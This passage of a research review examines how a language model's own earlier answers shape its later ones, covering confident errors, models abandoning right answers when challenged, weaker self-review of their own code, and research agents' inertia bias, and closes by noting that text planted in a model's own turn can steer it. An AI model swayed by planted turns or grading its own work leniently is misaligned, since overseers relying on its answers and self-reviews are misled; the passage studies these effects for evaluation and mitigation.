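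B-score can't separate these influences. A fall in frequency could mean that the model was guessing, that it took the repeated question as a complaint, or that it was trying to vary its answers. The single conversation also contains up to 29 earlier answers, so the score doesn't measure the effect of seeing any one of them.

### Accepting and rejecting answers

Vo and colleagues also used B-score to decide whether to accept a model's answer. When they combined it with another measure, such as the model's stated confidence, an answer had to pass a threshold on that measure first and then one on B-score. They counted how often each method accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones.

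The improvement over stated confidence was large. The improvement over plain frequency in separate conversations was mostly less than one percentage point on three standard question sets: CommonsenseQA, MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions.

Vo and colleagues report an overall gain on these sets of 2.9 points in one version of the abstract and 4.8 in the main text. Their conference slides repeat the 4.8, and the published abstract gives no number. They probably intended the higher figure. Either way, most of the overall gain must come from the comparison with stated confidence, because the gains over frequency were so small.

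A hypothetical example suggests why B-score adds little to frequency. If a model answers "Vättern" in 50% of separate conversations and in 30% of the turns in a single one, its B-score is 0.20, but the 50% frequency already shows that the model is unsure. B-score is useful only when a model gives an answer consistently in separate conversations but much less often in a single one, such as 90% versus 40% of the time.

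Even the small gains may be overstated, because the researchers chose the thresholds by grid search, trying many values and keeping the best. A rule with two thresholds can always match a rule with one, since the second can be loose enough to let every answer pass. Adding a useless score therefore can't lower accuracy on the questions used to choose the thresholds, and will often raise it slightly by chance. Only a test on new questions could show whether a gain of less than a point is real.

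Adding B-score helped more on other questions. It improved decisions by 9.3 points on the researchers' own random, easy and hard questions, and by 45.7 points on BBQ, a set of questions that tests for social stereotypes. The other measures must have done badly on BBQ, judging at most 54% of answers correctly, for a gain that large to be possible. B-score seems to work best where a model leans toward one of several options for no good reason, which is what its inventors designed it to detect. It takes 60 replies per question, compared with ten for DINCO.

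### False answers that don't change

Suppose a model says that the largest lake in Sweden is Vättern in all 30 separate conversations and in all 30 turns of a single conversation. The B-score is 0, the same as if the model had given the correct answer, Vänern, every time. Consistent errors like this most need flagging, because they can't be detected from how often the model gives an answer either.

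Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *The Alignment Paradox* that training a model as an assistant makes confident errors much more common. They asked five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters 22,267 factual questions, testing a base version and an instruction-tuned version of each. They counted a wrong answer as confident if the model gave the answer's tokens an average probability of at least 0.95. The base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors each, and the instruction-tuned versions made between 560 and 2,061.

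Asking again seldom corrected these errors. In ten new samples at a temperature of 0.7, 68% of the confident errors persisted in Mistral 7B and 72% in Qwen3-8B. The right answer appeared in only 6 to 7% of the samples.

Huang and colleagues then tested which measures could distinguish 500 confident errors from 500 confident right answers in each model. The table shows the AUCs.

| Measure | Mistral 7B | Qwen3-8B |
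|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency over ten samples | 0.535 | 0.516 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.661 | 0.723 |
| Entropy of the model's final predictions | 0.686 | 0.732 |

Self-consistency was barely better than guessing, which may be partly due to how the researchers selected the errors. In another analysis, they say their 500 errors had persisted over at least five samples. If they used the same set here, self-consistency had little chance of flagging the errors, and its AUC for all confident errors would probably be higher.

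The study didn't measure the own-answer shift, but a simple difference in probability would probably fail to flag wrong answers. If an answer has three tokens with an average probability of 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.86, so showing it to the model can raise that probability by at most 0.14, whether the answer is right or wrong. Log-odds would avoid this ceiling, and the entropy result suggests that small differences near certainty contain some information. But a log-odds shift would be worth measuring only if it improved on using the answer's probability alone, which requires no extra computation.

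Planting a different answer might work better, because its probability has more room to rise. Huang and colleagues found that when models were confidently wrong on TriviaQA, which has many questions about well-known subjects, the right answer's first token was among the model's top five candidates in 46% of cases for Mistral and 56% for Qwen. On PopQA, which includes many obscure people and works, the figures were 21% and 28%.

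Confident errors may therefore be of more than one kind. On a well-known subject, the model may know something about the right answer and might switch to it when shown it. On an obscure one, it may know nothing relevant and accept any plausible answer, as GPT-4.1 did when it gave high confidence to every possible length of a mufti's term. Its suggestibility would then show that it doesn't know the answer, even though it answered confidently. The shift would still miss a firm misconception if the model rejected every alternative, including the correct one.

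### Asking for a review

Huang and colleagues came closest to a shift-based test with a two-turn review. They showed each model its previous answer, asked whether it was correct, and told it to reply "I do not know" or correct the answer if it had any doubt. The table shows how many confident errors each model withdrew or corrected, and how many right answers it kept.

| Model | Errors removed without review | Errors removed with review | Right answers kept with review |
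|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.7% | 6.8% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 6.0% | 99.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 13.4% | 93.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.5% | 99.5% | 1.9% |

In Mistral and Qwen, a change was a fairly good sign that the first answer had been wrong, because these models changed fewer than 1% of their right answers. But they also changed only about one in sixteen of their wrong answers, so most errors went unflagged. Tülu, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on comparisons between better and worse replies, changed nearly all its answers. Its reaction therefore shows how it treats a request for review and gives almost no information about whether the first answer was right.

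A threshold that works for one model could therefore be useless for another. Comparing a model's reaction to one answer with its usual reaction would correct for some of the difference between models. It wouldn't help with Tülu, which reacted the same way to right and wrong answers.

### When the missing fact is a definition

Some errors are stable because nothing in the text suggests that information is missing. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes a contract that uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names in an attached list. Another clause requires a distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. When asked whether this includes a similar name that isn't on the list, GPT-5.6 Terra answered incorrectly if it saw only the reporting clause and correctly if it also saw the definition.

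The researchers invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group to control what the models could know. Some terms were common words with new meanings. Without the definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions wrong. For 93 of those, it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further samples. A majority vote among the samples still gave a wrong answer in 142 cases.

On a subset of 456 questions, stated confidence and disagreement among samples each ranked errors with an AUC of 0.62. For common words with new meanings, the AUC was 0.56 for disagreement and 0.46 for stated confidence, so the model was slightly more confident on average when it was wrong. Checking against other models was not much help either, since DeepSeek made 78% of the errors that GPT-6 Astra made on the same questions, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were unrelated.

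Wu and Xiao never showed a model its earlier answer, so they didn't test any form of the shift. But their results suggest a limit to what such a test could find. The model may know the usual meaning of "Trademarks" and have good reason to keep its answer, but its reaction to that answer can't supply the contract's definition. At best, a model calibrated on many contracts would be less sure of such answers in general, because contracts often give words narrower meanings.

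The researchers also tried having the model write its own explanation of each term before answering. Accuracy rose only from 69.9% to 70.8%, because the explanations fixed 86 wrong answers but made 79 right ones wrong. With the source's definition instead, accuracy was 96.6%.

The model's own explanations did not usefully improve its accuracy, but the answer changes they caused might still have helped identify wrong answers. The model corrected 38% of its wrong answers and changed 15% of its right answers to wrong ones. If someone had flagged every answer that changed, at least 52% of the flagged answers would have been wrong originally, compared with 30% of all answers. The true figure may be higher, because some wrong answers may have changed to different wrong ones. The 52% figure is calculated from Wu and Xiao's counts; they did not test flagging. The changes may also have occurred mostly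 on questions where the samples already disagreed, in which case flagging them would add little information.

### Room to reason after a challenge

How much a change of answer reveals also depends on what the model can do before it answers again. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) gave four small open models multiple-choice questions and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The challenge was the same for right and wrong answers, so it did not indicate whether the model had made a mistake. The models could write a reply of limited length before Lee recorded their final answer, but they did not use a separate reasoning mode.

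The table shows how often models abandoned right answers, which Lee calls caving, and how often they corrected wrong ones. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word. ARC is a set of school science questions.

| Model and questions | Maximum reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
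| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 tokens | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 tokens | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 256 tokens | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |

When allowed longer replies, the Qwen models corrected two to three and a half times as many errors, while how often they caved changed much less. Someone who tested only short replies would conclude that a challenge has no effect on accuracy or slightly lowers it.

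Lee gives a simple rule for when a challenge helps. If a is the model's initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, then accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − ak.

The change is positive when a is below c / (c + k). For Qwen3-4B on MMLU with long replies, this break-even point is 0.432 / (0.432 + 0.136) = 0.76. The model's initial accuracy was 0.66, so the challenge helped.

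The same quantities show how useful a change of answer is as a flag. Before the challenge, 34% of Qwen3-4B's answers on MMLU were wrong. Among answers that changed after a short reply, at least 43% had been wrong, so a change was only a slight warning. After a long reply, the figure was at least 62%. (Again, these are minimums that leave out changes from one wrong answer to another.)

Even then, the flag misses many errors and raises false alarms. With long replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers that it had initially given a probability of at least 90%, and OLMo-2 abandoned 12.8%. Ignorance doesn't easily explain this, unless many of those high-probability answers were lucky guesses.

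Lee also looked for a common cause of caving and self-correction inside the models. Lee trained a probe on a model's activations just after the challenge to predict whether the model would correct a wrong answer, then used the same probe to predict whether it would abandon a right one. With short replies, the probe had some success, with AUCs of 0.57 to 0.69, and added information beyond the model's initial confidence. With long replies, it added nothing. The activations were the same in both cases because the models had not yet begun to reply, so the difference must come from what they wrote afterwards.

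When models can do little reasoning, both kinds of change seem to reflect a general readiness to change answers. The two differ more when models can reason at length, probably because the model can work through the question again instead of only reacting to the challenge.

Short replies can also make a model appear to stick to its answers. When Lee made OLMo-2 answer immediately after the challenge, it never changed its answer, right or wrong. When it replied at length, it abandoned about a fifth of its right answers. Most measurements of the own-answer shift use the model's immediate probabilities, so they may miss a change that would appear after some reasoning.

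Lee's experiments used only multiple-choice questions, one form of challenge and models with up to 8 billion parameters. Larger models may correct themselves more often or give in to challenges less often.

### An experiment to separate the three views

Each experiment so far varies some of the factors that could cause a shift, but the experiments use different models, questions and follow-ups. The design below is this reference's proposal, not a published experiment. It would vary four factors on the same questions: whether the model knows the fact, whether its answer is visible, whether the answer is sampled or planted, and whether the prompt attributes the answer to the model or another model.

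*From Architecture to Output* (2026) is a partial precedent. It began with 111 responses in which a model had stated a wrong fact and built on it. The researchers replaced the wrong fact in the model's own turn with either the right one or a different wrong one, then let the model continue. They also asked the question with no earlier answer in the conversation. These conditions vary the content of the planted answer but not who supposedly gave it.

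The researcher first sorts the factual questions by asking each one in many separate conversations and several wordings. A fact counts as known if the model nearly always gives the right answer and rejects plausible alternatives. It counts as unknown if the answers vary, or if the fact is too recent for the training data. Firm misconceptions, where the model nearly always gives the same wrong answer, go in a separate group because a model can lack a fact without being unsure of it, which would blur the comparison.

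Every conversation contains the question, an earlier answer that is either visible or replaced by a placeholder, and the same request for a final answer. The request presents keeping the earlier answer and changing it as equally acceptable. The prompt attributes the earlier answer either to the model itself or to another model, and gives both the same record of accuracy so that a difference in apparent reliability can't be mistaken for the model favoring its own answers.

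If a researcher copies a model's sampled answer word for word into an otherwise identical conversation, the model can't react differently to the planted copy, because it receives exactly the same tokens. A useful test would therefore compare an answer in the model's own words with the same answer in another model's words. A second test would use wrong answers that the model almost never gives.

The researcher records the log-odds of the earlier answer, both immediately and after the model has had room to reason. In an invented example, a wrong answer has log-odds of −2.0 when hidden, −0.5 when shown as the model's own, and −1.2 when shown as another model's. The shifts from the hidden condition are 1.5 and 0.8, so about 0.8 of the 1.5 comes from seeing the answer at all and about 0.7 from its being labeled as the model's own.

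The views predict different results, at least in their simplest forms. The last row of the table adds a fifth condition, in which the context contains wrong answers to unrelated questions.

| Test | Ignorance view | Loyalty view | Ordinary-context view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known fact, wrong answer attributed to the model | Little shift | Clear shift | Little shift |
| Unknown fact, attributed to the model or to another | At least as large for the other model's answer | Larger for the model's own | About the same |
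| Same answer in the model's words or another's | About the same | Larger for its own words, if it recognises them | About the same, if both are equally natural |
| Wrong answers to unrelated questions | No effect | No effect | More errors |

A mixed result is likely, since the evidence already supports each view in some settings. The design would show how much each effect contributes in the same model and whether reasoning reduces all the effects or only some.

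The researcher should then compare the shift, on new questions, with measures that need less compute. The first step is to predict errors from an answer's frequency and probability alone, and the second is to add the shift and see whether the AUC rises. Each method should get the same number of calls to the model, and the researcher should set all thresholds beforehand on separate questions. The researcher should also report results for firm misconceptions separately, because a method can score well on average by catching hesitant guesses that frequency alone would have caught.

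## Putting the effect to use, and the risk of misuse

Developers can act on the effect of earlier answers without knowing its cause, because they control what goes into the context. They can leave an earlier reply out, shorten it, or have the model judge it in a new conversation. But later questions may depend on information in the earlier replies.

### Leaving out earlier replies

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing chatbot replies from 350 real conversations of 5 to 10 rounds each. Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2 answered each user message after the first, once with the full history and once with replies removed from it. GPT-5 then compared the two answers for quality and for staying on topic. Its judgment of quality matched a human's in 74 of the 80 comparisons checked.

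| What the model saw besides the new message | Models that kept their quality | Models that stayed on topic as well |
|---|---|---|
| User messages and one-sentence summaries of replies | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the latest exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User messages without replies | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The standard was lenient, because the researchers ignored small differences in how often each version won. Still, summaries or the latest exchange often met it with about an eighth of the context. An earlier abstract of *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* reported a reduction in context of up to tenfold.

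One reason is that 36.4% of the later user messages stood alone, such as a request in the middle of a chat to describe an imaginary Christopher Nolan film. Removing earlier replies made little difference for these messages, but did more harm for follow-ups. If a user asks for references and then writes that the second one doesn't work, the model needs the list to identify that reference. Other follow-ups, such as a request to use Python instead of Java, often make sense from the user's messages alone.

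Keeping a model's earlier replies in context can also cause errors. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for simplifying data, and later asked for t-SNE instead. The model carried over a setting from its UMAP code, which introduced a bug. Without the earlier reply in context, it wrote correct code. The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 to look for such problems, and it found them in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%).

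Huang and colleagues tested whether the length of the context caused the problems by replacing the earlier replies in 96 of these cases with unrelated text of the same length. All 96 problems disappeared. This suggests that the content of the replies mattered, but a model can't carry over a mistake that is no longer in its context, and some of the problems might have disappeared on any second attempt.

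In the main comparison, the earlier replies came from the original chatbots, so it doesn't show how models react to their own words. In a further test, the models were given replies they had written themselves. DeepSeek and GPT-OSS did better without these replies, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still did better with them. Another test used 103 school mathematics problems that the user revealed piece by piece. Models do worse on these than when they get the whole problem at once, and removing their earlier replies recovered part of the loss.

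Some of the advantage of summaries may come from shorter replies. Summaries cut the median reply length by about a quarter, and Qwen3-4B could write at most 1,024 tokens, so longer replies were more likely to reach the limit before finishing.

Ideally, a system would keep earlier replies only when the next message needs them. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to make that choice, and it kept more than 99% of the full history's performance. But it still used 87% of the tokens, so it saved far fewer than summaries did. Cheng and colleagues found that models can reject a draft and still follow its approach, so telling a model to disregard a bad reply is no substitute for removing it.

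### Reviewing work in a fresh session

Anthropic's *Best practices* for its coding tool, Claude Code, recommends having code reviewed in a fresh context, where the model "won't be biased toward code it just wrote". It also advises users to clear the session after two failed corrections and start again with a better prompt.

Khullar and colleagues provide good evidence that models judge their own work better in a fresh context. They had models fix real software problems and rate the correctness of their fixes, then ran tests to see which ones worked. In a new conversation, the ratings separated working from failing code almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC was 0.92 when the model rated its code in the turn after writing it, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in the same reply.

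When another model had written the code, the AUC was 0.99 even if the code appeared in the reviewer's own turn. A developer who tests a reviewer only on prepared examples would therefore overestimate how well it judges its own work.

Reviewing the same work a second time might help even without a new session. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tried to separate the effect of a second review from that of a new session. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), and separate sessions planted five errors in each. The model then reviewed the work under four conditions, with three runs of each.

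In the table, precision is the share of reported problems that matched planted errors, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review found. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are.

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review, original session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Second review, original session | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
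| Fresh session, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Fresh session, work and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |

The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the original session, but that comparison changes both the session and the number of reviews. The first reviews in the two sessions differed by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. An earlier version of the paper reported a significant advantage, but Song later excluded one run of the original-session reviews. Most of that run's findings appeared word for word in the script that created the result files, so they might not have been unedited model output.

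The model also reviewed the Korean work in different languages, using Korean in the original session and English in the fresh one. English may have helped it reason, but it may also have lowered its score, because the scoring program looked for Korean keywords.

Repeating a review makes the results worse even when each review has its own session. In Song's *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), one fresh review had an F1 of 37.6%, and adding a second independent review lowered it to 26.3%. (These scores are higher than in the first experiment because the scoring program changed.) On average, the second review found 0.43 more planted errors per piece of work but added about 4.5 false alarms, some of which may have been real faults that nobody had planted.

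Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which counted repeated findings against precision, and two independent reviewers naturally repeat each other. Without the repeats, average precision would still fall from about 34% to 24%. Song attributes the false alarms to pressure to report something new. Anthropic likewise warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some, even in sound work.

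A second review may catch more errors if it comes from a different model rather than from the same model in a new session. In Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, were no better than Claude's own.

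The errors found by original-session and fresh reviews overlapped by 60%, at least as high as the 52% overlap between two fresh reviews. If the original conversation had kept Claude from noticing particular errors, a fresh session should have found different ones. The overlap between fresh reviews by Claude and reviews by GPT-5.4 was 46%.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Khullar and colleagues, who found the strongest bias when models judged code they had written themselves. Song planted the errors afterwards, so the model's context contained no earlier reasoning supporting them. A fresh session may help more with a model's real mistakes than it did with Song's planted ones.

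A fresh session could also help for reasons unrelated to authorship. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models reason more briefly and check themselves less when the prompt contains extra material, such as earlier turns or long unrelated text. The researchers removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and had the models rewrite the ending in different contexts. With extra context, models were more likely to stop reasoning and used fewer words associated with checking.

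### Research agents that stick to their searches

A research agent answers a question by searching the web, opening pages and searching again if necessary. In *From Inertia to Objectivity*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that such agents show what the paper calls inertia bias: they judge the results of a search less objectively when the search appears to be their own.

Their benchmark, IBIS, contains 454 questions, each with a search query and the Google results for it. In 245 cases, three people agreed that the results were irrelevant, so the agent should search again. In the other 209, they agreed that at least one result looked worth opening. Each model saw the results either as the outcome of a search in its own turn or as information from outside. The table shows how often each model made the right choice.

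| Model | Irrelevant results, own search | Irrelevant results, outside information | Promising results, own search | Promising results, outside information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66% | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68% | 82% | 95% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 62% | 98% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 59% | 98% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 25% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen3-max | 26% | 41% | 98% | 97% |

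All six models rejected irrelevant results more often when the search wasn't their own, by 14 to 39 percentage points. They were also less likely to open promising pages, but by a smaller margin of 1 to 12 points. Part of the effect is therefore a general readiness to click after their own searches.

Ignorance can't explain the difference, because the models had the same question and results in both cases. Loyalty may not fully explain it either, because opening a page is a natural step after a search in a record of an agent at work, and a model could be continuing that pattern. Attributing the search to another agent would help to tell these explanations apart, but neither version did this. A model didn't need to have written the query to show the difference, since Qwen3-max wrote all the queries and had one of the smallest gaps.

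Zhang and colleagues distinguish inertia from sycophancy because the model is responding to its own earlier query, plan or conclusion rather than a user's opinion. They also distinguish it from confirmation bias because the agent is persisting with a course of action rather than a belief. The researchers didn't examine the models' internals, so these distinctions describe when inertia occurs but don't establish whether it shares a mechanism with sycophancy.

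The remedy is to make two decisions separately from the agent's history. Before the agent opens a page, a separate call gives the model only the task, the current query and the results, and the model decides whether any results are relevant. If none are, it rewrites the query. When the agent is ready to answer, another component turns its work into a chain of short steps and checks whether each conclusion follows from the facts it relies on. The agent receives the resulting suggestions but can overrule them.

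On the GAIA questions, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 54.9% to 61.8% and GPT-4.1's from 59.4% to 67.9%, compared with the agent software it was based on. GPT-4o also used 33% fewer tokens. Its accuracy was 59.4% without the page filter and 57.0% without the final check, so both components contributed, though they add checks as well as removing history. In a small test on 50 questions, a filter that kept the agent's history cut searches by 9% compared with no filter, while a filter without that history cut them by 22%, so the isolation itself probably matters.

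The filter can also discard useful pages. In one case, an agent needed a figure from a company's annual report, but the filter rejected the report because the search result showed only its title and date. Agents often recovered from such errors by searching again.

Training may reduce the need for isolation. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to make the right choice after its own first search. The trained model rejected 67% of irrelevant results when the search was its own and 69% when it wasn't.

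### Consequences for testing

A test score can depend on what the model has already said. If a tester asks 50 questions in one conversation, the last answer may reflect the previous 49 answers. Asking each question in a separate conversation is better for measuring what a model knows, but it may give a misleading picture of how a product performs when its users have long conversations.

*Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) measured the second problem by giving models only the last message of a conversation. The answer was materially different in 44.7% of cases, after the sample was weighted to reflect the conversations eligible for the study. The paper recommends that tests handle conversation history as the product does, including any shortening or summarising.

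Question order matters most obviously when researchers use models to simulate survey respondents. *CAPE* (2025) gave models personality tests with their earlier answers in context. When the question order changed, the profiles of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo stayed stable, as people's do, but those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B shifted considerably, especially when questions about the same trait were grouped together.

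*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) repeated a survey experiment on affordable housing with four models. The order of the questions about nearby and distant housing changed the estimated effect of distance in all four. The human results showed no significant change, though the study didn't directly test whether the models were more sensitive to question order than people.

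Testers can look for such effects by asking two questions in both orders. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) does this with the first answer left in the conversation, and also swaps which option is A and which is B. The swap helps show whether a model is influenced by the meaning of its first answer or is just repeating a letter.

Armstrong found that the internal causes of order effects vary with the model, its later training and the system prompt, so a result for one model may not apply to its next release. Armstrong therefore recommends testing for order effects before relying on simulated responses. In some models, removing the commitment direction also changes answers to questions asked on their own, so it is not a ready-made fix.

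The same influence creates a risk of misuse, because text placed in a model's own turn can steer what it says next.
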